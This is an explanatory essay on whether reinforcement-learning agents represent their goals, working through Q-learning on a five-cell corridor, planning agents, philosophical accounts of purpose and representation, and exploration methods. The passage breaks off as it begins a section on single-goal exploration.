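# Do reinforcement-learning agents represent their objectives during trial-and-error search?

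## What does a reinforcement-learning agent do when it learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trying actions and adjusting to a numerical reward, without being told which actions are right. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) recounts how researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, chess and Go, robots that manipulate objects, and language models that reason about mathematics. A trained agent usually looks purposeful. It heads for the exit of a maze, or sacrifices a piece and wins the game. The learning procedure can produce such behaviour without any internal state that represents the exit or the win, so an observer who naturally says that the agent was trying to get out or win may be wrong about what is happening inside it.

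"Objective" here can mean either a training objective or a represented goal. The training objective is the quantity that the designer's reward signal measures and that learning tends to increase. A represented goal is an internal state that helps select actions because it stands for a condition to bring about. Every reinforcement-learning agent has a training objective, but whether a particular agent also has a represented goal depends on what internal states the learning procedure produces in it.

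### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The value function is a set of learned estimates of the total future reward that follows a state or an action.

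Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A discount between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step late and 0.81 if it arrives two steps late.

The formalism has no separate term for a goal. Its working assumption, the "reward hypothesis", is that all goals and purposes can be treated as maximising expected cumulative reward. Engineers who speak of "the agent's goal" therefore often mean only the reward. Every agent has a goal in this sense by definition, so having one implies nothing about the agent's internal states.

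### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that it converges. They present it as a way for agents to learn to act optimally without building maps of their surroundings, which makes it a good test case. The algorithm keeps one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent changes exactly one of these numbers:

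Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "becomes". On the right-hand side, Q(s, a) is the old estimate, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the agent's new state. V(s′) is the largest Q-value in the table for s′. The discount γ shrinks it because rewards that follow s′ come a step later. The sum r + γ × V(s′) is therefore a new estimate of the same quantity as Q(s, a), made one step later and including the actual reward r. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one, from no change at 0 to full replacement at 1.

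The formula uses the state s′ only after the agent has reached it, and the rule doesn't involve predicting which state an action will lead to. To act, the agent looks up the numbers for its current state and takes the action with the largest number. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, which keeps it from settling too early.

With bounded rewards, Watkins and Dayan showed, the table converges with probability 1 to the true optimal values, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. (For each pair, the rates must add up to infinity and their squares to a finite sum.)

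### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells. It starts each run in cell 1 and can step left or right, but a step left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The table has eight entries, one for each action in each of cells 1 to 4, and all of them start at zero.

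On the first run the two entries for each cell are equal, so the agent chooses at random. It takes 20 steps on average to reach cell 5, though the shortest route takes four. Every step before the last leaves the entry it updates at 0, since 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. The last step, right from cell 4, changes one of the eight entries to 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5.

Suppose the second run goes straight to the goal. The values of "right" in cells 1 and 2 stay at zero, because those steps lead to cells with no positive entry. The step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, whose best entry is now 0.5, so the value of "right" in cell 3 becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The value of "right" in cell 4 rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Each further straight run extends the positive values back by one cell.

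| Value of "right" in | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After run 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

(A constant learning rate breaks the condition on the squares, but nothing in the corridor happens by chance, and there the numbers settle anyway.)

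Before the first reward, nothing in the table refers to cell 5. If the designer had put the reward in cell 3, or left it out, the entries at this stage would still be zeros and the agent would still choose at random. It first reaches cell 5 by luck, so the first run is a search for cell 5 only from the designer's point of view.

After the fourth run the agent walks straight to cell 5 from wherever it starts, and an onlooker would say that it is heading there. Its table still has no row for cell 5, and no entry records that "right" in cell 4 leads to it. The entry for "right" in cell 4 is only the number 0.938. Suppose that entering cell 5 gave a reward of 0.1 without ending the run, and that entering a sixth cell beyond it gave a reward of 1. In the limit, the value of "right" in cell 4 would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as before, and the other entries for cells 1 to 4 would also be unchanged.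 Nobody could tell from those eight numbers which of the two corridors the agent had learned in. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, a primer for biologists by Drummond and Niv, gives the general reason, which is that a stored value of this kind combines past rewards and transitions into one total, and the algorithm does not keep the separate parts.

The numbers do predict how much reward will come, but not what will bring it. They rise towards cell 5, and the agent follows that rise. The rise comes from discounting. Without it, all eight entries, "left" as well as "right", would approach 1, and the finished table would favour neither direction.

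### Models and networks

The corridor agent is model-free, meaning that its designer built in no component that predicts what its actions will do to the environment. A model-based agent uses such predictions to choose its actions. In the corridor, it would store the result of each step it has seen, such as that "right" in cell 4 leads to cell 5 and that entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1. Every successful run from cell 1 to cell 5 includes a step right from each of cells 1 to 4, so after one such run this agent can work out the whole bottom row of the table before the second run begins, while the Q-learner still has only one non-zero entry.

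Drummond and Niv illustrate the difference with a blocked road. An agent with a map can plan a new way home as soon as it is told about the block. An agent that relies on stored values cannot use this information, so it has to run into the block and learn from the resulting prediction errors. However, searching a map for possible routes takes time and computation, sometimes prohibitively much, whereas picking the largest stored value is easy.

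The two designs overlap. Watkins and Dayan point out that an agent that remembers its past steps can apply the update to them repeatedly, and that doing so endlessly amounts to computing the best actions for the sample of the environment it has experienced. In the corridor, replaying the first run would fill in the whole bottom row without the agent taking another step. The table would still hold only eight numbers, but they would be the results of something like planning.

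Training an agent on a richer set of goals may make its values carry more information about its environment. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), a model-free agent does not in general encode its environment uniquely, which is the problem in the two-corridor example. The paper hypothesizes that values learned for a sufficiently rich set of goals do determine a unique world model, meaning information that can be used to predict the next state from the current state and an action, and that this model is as accurate as the values. In its experiments, a procedure called P-learning extracted accurate models from agents trained on even very few goals, and the accuracy of an agent's model correlated closely with its performance (rank correlation 0.98). This is evidence that an outside analyst can recover the information, but it does not establish that the agent uses it when it acts.

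Tables are also impractical for most problems of interest. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ positions. For such problems, designers replace the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that computes values or action probabilities from the state. Each update changes the weights, which changes the output for many states at once, including states the agent has never visited. The convergence proof no longer applies, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning can fail to converge when the values are not stored in a table.

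The layers between input and output matter more for the question of represented goals. The designer of a table fixes the meaning of every entry, whereas the designer of a network fixes the meaning of only the inputs and outputs. Training shapes the activations in between, and nobody specifies what they mean. They might amount to a compressed table of reward predictions, or they might include a pattern that stands for cell 5. We cannot tell which from the learning rule alone.

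### Where an objective could be found

Someone who says that an agent "has the objective" of reaching cell 5 could be speaking of five different places.

One is the designer's reward function. In the corridor, this is a line of code that returns 1 when the new cell is cell 5, so cell 5 does appear by name. But reinforcement-learning theory counts the reward function as part of the environment, even when it runs on the same computer as the agent. The agent receives only the resulting number.

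The learning rule makes actions more likely when reward has followed them, so in a loose sense it is directed at reward in general. It cannot be directed at cell 5 in particular, because the same formula is used for corridors, backgammon and video games. Evolutionary methods are even simpler. They run many policies, keep those that collected the most reward, vary them slightly and repeat, without estimating the value of any state.

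The value function is a third candidate, and the corridor example shows what it contains in the simplest case. Some agents act without one. In actor–critic methods, a value estimator called the critic helps train the policy, and the designer can discard it once training ends.

If an agent that receives no description of its goal still represents one, the representation must be in the trained policy's activations, and finding it requires experiments on the network.

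Finally, the designer can supply a goal as input. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of what to achieve along with the state. *Subjective functions* (2025) formalizes this by indexing both the reward and the value function by the current goal. If the corridor agent received a target cell as a second input, it would need a larger table, with one block of entries per target. The numeral 5 would then appear in the agent's input, though in a table it would only select the right block.

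The goal an agent receives can differ from the goals at work inside it. In the hierarchical design of *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), an encoder learns, together with the policy, to turn the state and the goal into an internal code. After training, the designers detach the encoder, and a higher-level policy predicts a code for a subgoal. The policy that picks the movements receives this code but never the final goal. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) separates external goals, supplied when the policy runs, from internal goals, which are lasting subroutines that organise the policy's behaviour. Success on the external goal counts regardless of which internal goals the program used. The policy there is a C program, so a reader can inspect both kinds of goal, but nobody can simply read off the internal goals of a neural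 network.

### Search over policies and search over plans

"Search" also has two meanings. In the first, the learning rule searches over policies during training. The corridor allows 16 policies that make a fixed choice in each cell (two options in each of four cells), and training moves the agent from one to another according to the rewards from its past actions. This search needs the reward function but, as the table of zeros shows, it doesn't need anything in the agent that represents cell 5.

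An agent that searches over plans does so when it is choosing what to do. It forms possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, compares the predicted results and acts on the comparison. To make that comparison, it must have the predicted outcomes available internally.

An agent can combine trial-and-error learning with planning. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, learned its value function by playing many games against itself, and also looked a few moves ahead before each move. Tesauro found that looking further ahead gave better moves. Dyna-type agents use a learned model during training to generate simulated steps for the Q-learning update, then act by choosing the action with the highest learned value. An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it is planning. For example, a simple learner at noughts and crosses that compares only the positions its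 own next move could produce, and has no model of its opponent, can learn to set traps several moves deep for a careless player.

Whether an agent represents its objective during search therefore depends on the kind of search. A search over policies can succeed without such a representation, as it does in the corridor example. An agent that searches over plans must at least use predicted outcomes to choose between them. If a network was trained without a model, we know from its design that nobody built in a planner, but training may still have produced one.

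## What would count as representing or anticipating an objective?

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers and engineers tried to explain purposeful behaviour without assuming that anything inside the system stands for its purpose. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, lists Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff among those who tried to replace words like "goal" and "purpose" with other descriptions. If such a replacement works, the corridor agent's behaviour can be directed at cell 5 whether or not the agent represents cell 5.

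### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave the best-known account of this kind in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only how an object's outputs relate to its inputs, not its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement isn't directed to any final condition.

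The torpedo works by negative feedback. The gap between its present state and the goal controls its next movement, and signals from the goal restrict any output that would overshoot it. If the damping is poor, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

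Their scheme also covers anticipation. An amoeba follows a moving source, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which they called "predictive" behaviour. They noted that such behaviour needs a suitable internal organisation, but the label describes only the cat's path and doesn't require any state of the cat to represent the mouse's future position.

Later accounts relied less on feedback and more on the overall pattern of behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Nagel's version, which has two main marks of goal-directedness. Plasticity means a system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

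The trained corridor agent seems to have both marks. It reaches cell 5 from any starting cell, and if someone pushes it back from cell 4 to cell 2, it walks right again. But a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there if pushed. Nagel added a condition to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, though Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. The corridor agent is an awkward case for it, because the agent moves toward higher stored numbers much as the marble rolls down the bowl.

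### The missing goal

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem, using the example of a cat waiting for a mouse at an empty mousehole. No mouse is there to send signals, and there is no distance between cat and mouse for feedback to reduce. Okasha's example is a salmon that swims towards the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. He concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness, because behaviour can have a goal that is never reached or doesn't exist.

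A defender of the behavioural accounts could answer that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out. Okasha allows that such appeals to hypothetical behaviour may help, but he still thinks it is better to look inside the system, because what a system actually does fits many different goals. For example, a cat waiting for a mouse and a cat enjoying a warm draught from the hole may behave identically all afternoon.

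This is why a missing goal is a reason to posit a representation. A cat can have an internal state that stands for a mouse even when there is no mouse, and that state can explain both why the cat stays and what would end its wait. Okasha describes one way this could work, in which a system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with the actual situation, and acts to change that situation. The inner state need not be conscious. He is less sure that the idea extends to everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's development into a frog.

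The objection shows that behaviour directed at a missing goal needs some internal state that outlasts the goal, but in a reinforcement-learning agent that state need not stand for the goal. Suppose the designer removes the reward from cell 5 after training and switches off further updates. The agent still walks to cell 5, just as the salmon swims to the dry stream, even though its table contains no reference to cell 5.

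Okasha similarly warns that animals can appear to plan when they are following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the ground before setting off. Experiments showed that their rule is based on whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view.

### From reward prediction to plan

When people say that an agent foresees or pursues something, they may be crediting it with any of four things.

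| Attribution | What the agent must contain | Does the corridor Q-table have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | An estimate of how much reward will follow | Yes: after run 4, the entry for "right" in cell 4 is 0.938 |
| Outcome expectation | A state that specifies which particular result an action will have | No: nothing in the table links "right" in cell 4 to cell 5 |
| Represented goal | A state that stands for a condition to bring about, and helps select actions for that reason | Not for the condition of being in cell 5 |
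| Plan | A sequence of possible future actions, evaluated by its predicted results and then used in acting | No: the agent looks up one action at a time |

"Anticipate" can refer to either of the top two rows. Someone who expects good news without knowing what it will be has something like a reward prediction, while someone who expects a letter offering them a job has an outcome expectation. The Q-learner anticipates only in the first sense.

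The attributions get stronger down the table, but the stronger ones don't always include the weaker ones. An agent could store the fact that "left" in cell 1 leads back to cell 1 and never use it, so an outcome expectation need not serve any goal. A thermostat's setting arguably stands for a temperature to bring about, although the thermostat predicts nothing. A plan needs both predicted results and some way to rank them.

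*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes R-Max, an algorithm that contains what a plan requires. It keeps one table of the states it predicts will follow each action and another of the reward it predicts in each state. To choose an action, it calculates the cumulative reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, then takes the first action of the best one. Looking four steps ahead from cell 1, it would compare 16 sequences and find that only four steps to the right reach cell 5. If it looked only three steps ahead, every sequence would score 0, and it would have no basis for choosing "right". The 1 beside cell 5 in its reward table is also a fair candidate for a represented goal, because it makes the calculation favour sequences that end there.

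### When an internal state counts as a representation

Whether an agent represents or anticipates an objective depends on what it takes for a state to stand for something. Four criteria are useful: the state carries information about what it stands for, affects behaviour because it carries that information, can be wrong, and combines with new knowledge. They come from different authors, who do not all accept the whole list.

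The criteria of information and use come from Fred Dretske, a philosopher who wanted to explain how thought can govern behaviour. As Butlin sets out his account, an internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state, and the correlation must be part of the reason it learns to do so. Butlin's example is a bird whose visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state gets it food because pellets are there, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and it causes the pecking because of what it represents.

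The corridor agent seems to meet these conditions for its own location. The input for cell 4 correlates with being in cell 4, and the agent learns to step right when it receives that input because stepping right from there leads to reward. But the bird's state is about pellets already in front of it. A represented goal has to stand for something that hasn't happened yet, so meeting Dretske's conditions for the present situation doesn't show that the agent represents a goal.

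A correlation alone also leaves no room for error. Falling leaves go with cold weather, but leaves that fall in a warm spell are not mistaken. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning through biological norms that make error possible. Learning can also make error possible, as in the bird's case. If the bird pecks at a red bead, its visual state is in error because that state came to control pecking through its connection with pellets. Goals fail differently from expectations. The waiting cat's expectation of a mouse is false, but its goal of catching one is only unfulfilled.

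Accuracy may be the wrong standard for the states that reinforcement-learning agents use. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, against the radical enactivists, philosophers who hold that someone can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues think the enactivists have the wrong kind of representation in mind, perceptual states that record how things are. They argue that the important states in reinforcement learning stand in for the estimated outcomes of actions. Their two examples are value estimates and models that predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, called forward models. Both succeed by helping the agent gain reward, and an agent may represent its environment in any way that helps it do so.

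The corridor supports part of this argument. After the fourth run, every number for "right" is below its limit. The entry for cell 1 is 0.046 when it should be 0.729, yet the agent takes the shortest route, because its success depends on which entry in each cell is larger and hardly at all on how accurate the entries are. But 0.046 is still wrong as an estimate of future reward, and the learning rule works by correcting such errors. A value estimate can therefore be wrong, as the criterion requires, even if we judge the agent only by the reward it collects.

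The criterion of combining with new knowledge comes from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026). They start from two properties of goals, which they do not offer as necessary and sufficient conditions. First, goals control rational behaviour. A person whose goal is to run the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the starting line. A desire may have no effect on behaviour, and a habit may not be rational. Second, goals are compositional, meaning that they combine with one another and with knowledge in ways that change behaviour systematically. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

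Abel and Ho use a rat and three cheeses to show why it matters whether goals or behaviours are combined. In one situation, the rat's goal is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In another, it is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal detours to its small cheese. If the small cheeses lie on opposite sides of the direct line to the big one, averaging the two routes cancels the detours, and the rat walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. Combining the goals gives "reach all three cheeses", and the best behaviour for that is a new route that collects both small cheeses on the way. In general, a combination of two optimal behaviours need not be optimal for the combination of their goals.

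An agent that stores only its finished behaviour can combine only the routes it has stored. An agent that represents its goals can combine the goals and work out a new route, if it has the means to do so. Stored rewards and values can sometimes be combined too, so what an agent can compose depends on its design. Abel and Ho cite work by Tasse and colleagues in which, under a few assumptions, rewards of the usual kind obey a logic of "and", "or" and "not".

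The corridor can show how an agent combines a goal with new knowledge. Suppose a door opens from cell 1 straight into cell 4 after training has finished and the learned values have converged. An agent that stores a model can add the fact that the door leads to cell 4. It then calculates that the door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, against 0.729 for walking, and uses it at once. The Q-learner cannot store this fact. It gets a new entry for the door, starting at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry rises to 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.788, so the agent has to go through the door three times before it prefers the door to walking. Until then, it takes the door only when it chooses at random.

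Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. On the interpretation they explore, rewards belong to the form, and the meaning is a preference among policies. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because if the designer multiplied every reward in the corridor by 7, all the values would be seven times as large and the agent would still prefer the same policies. An analyst therefore needs to know what an agent compares a number with to interpret that number.

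A goal might also shape how an agent categorises its experiences without being a separate item inside it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, the agent's goal determines which experiences it groups together. A walker who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as equivalent, but one who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. The goal of such an agent would be reflected in its categories, so researchers looking for a single internal state that stands for "coffee" could miss it.

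### Goals that depend on how an agent learned

Butlin argues for attributing goals to reinforcement-learning agents on grounds that don't depend on representation. The argument starts from a problem for Dretske's account of representation, which was also meant as an account of agency. Engineers trained the image classifier AlexNet by supervised learning, showing it pictures and giving it the correct label after each attempt. After training, some pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas, and the pattern causes the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak to establish agency.

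Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways that matter to Butlin. The feedback doesn't specify the correct output, and each output affects the next input. Success is also measured over a whole episode, so an action that brings no reward itself, such as stepping right from cell 1 of the corridor, can become established because of what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. On his view, something is an agent if and only if it has come to produce outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their instrumental value. He holds that all and only agents in this sense have goals.

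This view excludes some programs that researchers study as reinforcement learners. In a bandit problem, a program chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin says that such programs are not generally agents. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer doesn't qualify either, because it hasn't learned. A trained agent whose learning has been switched off still counts, because its earlier learning explains what it does.

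Butlin's hardest case is a new network that engineers train, by supervised learning, to copy the corridor agent's policy. The copy also steps right in every cell, but on his view it has no goal, because its own learning was never sensitive to what the steps lead to. He accepts that two machines with the same dispositions can differ in this way, and that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance, would not immediately be an agent.

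Butlin gives a good reason to treat the corridor agent differently from an image classifier, but not a good reason to think that the agent represents cell 5 anywhere. A goal that depends on an agent's history cannot be found by inspecting its present state. Butlin says explicitly that his account isn't about representation, and that it isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal instead of from habit.

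Butlin's other argument concerns a more demanding form of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he holds that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward with a model are capable of what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The contrast between Q-learning and R-Max in his earlier paper helps to explain why. Q-learning passes information about reward back to earlier actions during learning, whereas R-Max predicts where its actions will lead when it chooses between them. If R-Max steps right in cell 1, it does so partly because it predicts that this step begins a route to cell 5, and a change in that prediction could change the step immediately. When the Q-learner steps right, it relies only on the value 0.729 stored in its table, although the route to cell 5 explains how it learned that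 value.

Even so, Butlin doesn't think agency in general requires reasoning at the moment of choice. DQN, a program that learned Atari games by combining Q-learning with a neural network, does little more reasoning before each output than AlexNet does. But he thinks the two produce their outputs for very different reasons, and that only their learning histories show this.

### Is a cached value a representation of the objective?

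There is a serious case that a cached value (a stored number like those in the corridor agent's table) represents the objective. In the limit, each value of "right" is 0.9 raised to the number of steps remaining after the present one, so an analyst who knows the discount and the size of the reward can work out how far away the reward is. The numbers came to control the agent's choices through their connection with later reward, and they can be wrong. They therefore meet three of the four criteria, at least where the condition in question is future reward. Rusanen and colleagues go further and hold that value estimates represent goals in terms of expected outcomes, such as the long-term reward that would follow from grasping the leaf.

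The case against representation is that the eight numbers don't specify which cell the agent is heading for. Two different corridors can produce the same numbers, so they don't distinguish heading for cell 5 from heading for a cell beyond it. Rusanen and colleagues' own view of reward makes this objection hard to answer. They deny that the reward a monkey gets is the grapefruit itself, and that a reward signal indicates the presence of any independent feature of the environment. By the same reasoning, a value estimate doesn't stand for cell 5 either. Their fuller case for representation also relies on forward models, which the Q-learner lacks. The door example also shows how little an agent can do with new knowledge when it relies on cached values.

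The objective could instead be reward itself, with cell 5 only the place where the designer put it. The stored values estimate the quantity that training tends to increase, so perhaps the agent does represent its training objective. But estimating a quantity is different from having it as a goal. In actor–critic methods, the critic makes the same kind of estimate and never selects an action. The Q-learner also has a rule that picks the action with the largest stored value, and one could say that the table and the rule together represent reward as something to pursue.

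That reading is defensible, but it attributes very little to the agent, because every Q-learner would then have the same goal, no matter where its designer put the reward.

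## Is exploration blind, or is it guided by an expected result?

Exploration means taking actions to find out what they lead to. An agent that has never succeeded cannot simply be repeating what worked, so its exploration is a good place to look for anticipation. The corridor agent finds its first reward only by luck. Other agents search more systematically before their first reward, and some appear to head for a place they have never been.

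### Blind trials and inner trials

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention". More than half a century of dispute followed, and Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suspects that neither side had properly defined blindness. We can call a trial blind if what makes it likely to be tried is independent of whether it will succeed. A note on Campbell in *Quotes*, a collection from the International Society for the Systems Sciences, gives the same condition, that the source of the variants is unrelated to whatever favours keeping them.

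Blind trials need not be random. Someone who opens a combination lock by trying 000, 001, 002 and so on follows a strict order that has nothing to do with the right combination. Blind trials can also favor the right answer by luck, without foresight. Simonton describes an idea by its initial probability of being generated, its final usefulness, and any prior knowledge of that usefulness. A corridor agent that happened to start with a preference for stepping right would be likely to succeed, but would have no prior knowledge that stepping right was useful.

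If the designer had built in that preference because the reward was on the right, the knowledge would be the designer's. Campbell made a similar point about the Logic Theorist, Herbert Simon's early theorem-proving program. He wrote that its selectivity "represents already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" (quoted in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*). An agent built on a pretrained language model starts its first trial with a great deal of such wisdom. *The Principle of Blind Variation* goes further, arguing that the expectations that guide our trials come from earlier trial and error.

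The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1974) noted that the Law of Effect, the principle that rewarded behaviour tends to recur, closely resembles natural selection. He later arranged creatures in a "Tower of Generate and Test" according to where they make their trials, as Godfrey-Smith (2025) recounts in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test an action in an inner model first and discard bad options without performing them. Gregorian creatures, at the top, also use social tools such as language.

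The Q-learner is Skinnerian, while R-Max is Popperian because it compares predicted results before it acts. R-Max still generates its candidates blindly, since it lists every possible sequence, including useless ones. Its foresight comes from choosing among them by their predicted results, and the accuracy of those predictions depends on its model. It has no data about what happens in cell 5 until it has visited that cell, so even a Popperian creature has to explore an unfamiliar place.

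### The price of blindness

How long blind search takes depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. In the corridor, a wrong step sets it back by at most one cell. From cell 1, a random walker steps right half the time and otherwise stays where it is, so it needs 2 steps on average to reach cell 2. From cell 2, it steps left half the time and must then return to cell 2 before it can advance. If h₁ and h₂ are the average numbers of steps needed to advance from cells 1 and 2, then h₂ = 1 + ½ × (h₁ + h₂), which gives h₂ = h₁ + 2 = 4. The average rises by 2 with each further cell, so crossing five cells takes 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 steps on average. For n cells the total is n × (n − 1). A corridor of twenty cells therefore takes 380 steps on average, compared with 19 by the direct route.

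A lock that resets after every error takes much longer to open by random pressing. Suppose it has two buttons and opens after ten correct presses in a row. Let T be the average number of presses needed to get k − 1 correct in a row, and T′ the average number needed for k. After reaching k − 1, the agent presses once more, and half the time it has to start again. So T′ = T + 1 + ½ × T′, or T′ = 2 × T + 2. The average is 2 presses for a run of one, 6 for two, 14 for three and 30 for four, and it reaches 2,046 for ten and 4,094 for eleven.

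An agent can do far better without foreseeing that the lock will open. Suppose it can tell how far along the sequence it is and never repeats an error at the same position. A wrong press at position k wastes k presses, counting the correct ones before it. Even if the agent makes every possible error once, it wastes only 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 presses, and the successful run takes 10 more, for a total of at most 65. The improvement comes entirely from remembering what it has tried.

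### Methods of exploration

An agent that acts at random does not anticipate any result. Methods based on optimism make it prefer untried actions. If the designer starts every entry in the corridor table at 1 instead of 0, an unrewarded step between two unexplored cells lowers its entry to 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1) = 0.95. The untried action in the same cell still has the value 1, so the agent takes it on its next visit. The agent predicts high reward from everything unfamiliar, and most of those predictions are false, but they lead it to try a wider range of actions.

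A novelty bonus has a similar effect by giving the agent extra reward for unfamiliar states. In one common version, called random network distillation, one network learns to imitate another's output, and the bonus is its error, which is large in states the agent has seldom visited. Such an agent anticipates novelty, which may have nothing to do with success. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this bonus in a maze of four rooms, one of which had an extra coordinate that changed at random at every step. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent that explored towards a fixed goal.

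In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about its environment, draws one, and acts as if it were true. Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor and has two hypotheses, that the reward is in cell 1 or that it is in cell 5. If it draws the first, it walks two steps left, finds nothing and rules that hypothesis out. It then draws the second and walks four steps right, so it needs at most 6 steps to find the reward. A random walker starting from cell 3 needs 14 on average to reach cell 5. The sampler has an outcome expectation because it predicts a particular result at a particular place, although the prediction may well be wrong. Each attempt also tests a hypothesis, and the result guides the agent's later choices, but the agent doesn't predict how much it will learn.

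The remaining method gives the agent a description of a goal, and the agent explores by trying to reach that goal. The description may have no useful effect on what the agent does, even though this method looks like the clearest case of anticipation.

### Changing the goal before the first success

One test is to change the goal before the agent has reached it. If the goal guides exploration, the agent's first attempts should change too.

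| Method | What the agent anticipates | If the goal changes before any success |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Nothing | First attempts stay the same |
| Optimism or a novelty bonus | Reward or novelty in unfamiliar places | First attempts stay the same |
| Sampling a hypothesis | The result predicted by the hypothesis it has drawn | They change only if the agent's hypotheses change |
| A goal given as input | The goal, if the agent can connect the description with places or actions | They can change |

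For agents that explore through random actions, optimism or novelty, the result follows from the design. The goal affects these agents only through the reward, so with the same random numbers, moving the reward doesn't change their behavior until they reach its old or new location.

The test can mislead in both directions. An agent can't respond to a change it has no way of detecting, so a negative result counts against anticipation only if the agent has received some information about the new goal. A positive result can also be uninformative, because an untrained network may respond to any change in its input, including a meaningless one. For a positive result to count as evidence of anticipation, the agent's attempts should shift towards the new goal, and by more than they would if the input were replaced with noise.

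An agent that uses a table with a separate block of entries for each target receives the goal, but the goal doesn't guide its first attempts. Before any success, changing the target from 5 to 4 only switches the agent from one block of zeros to another, and it keeps choosing at random. For the goal to guide first attempts, the agent must already have learned something that applies to places it hasn't reached.

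### One distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one difficult goal to attempt in every episode. In three of their tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, a block in a bin or a peg in a hole. In the fourth, a point had to find its way through a spiral maze. The agent received an observation of the finished state, such as the block in the bin, but no reward, demonstrations or easier goals.

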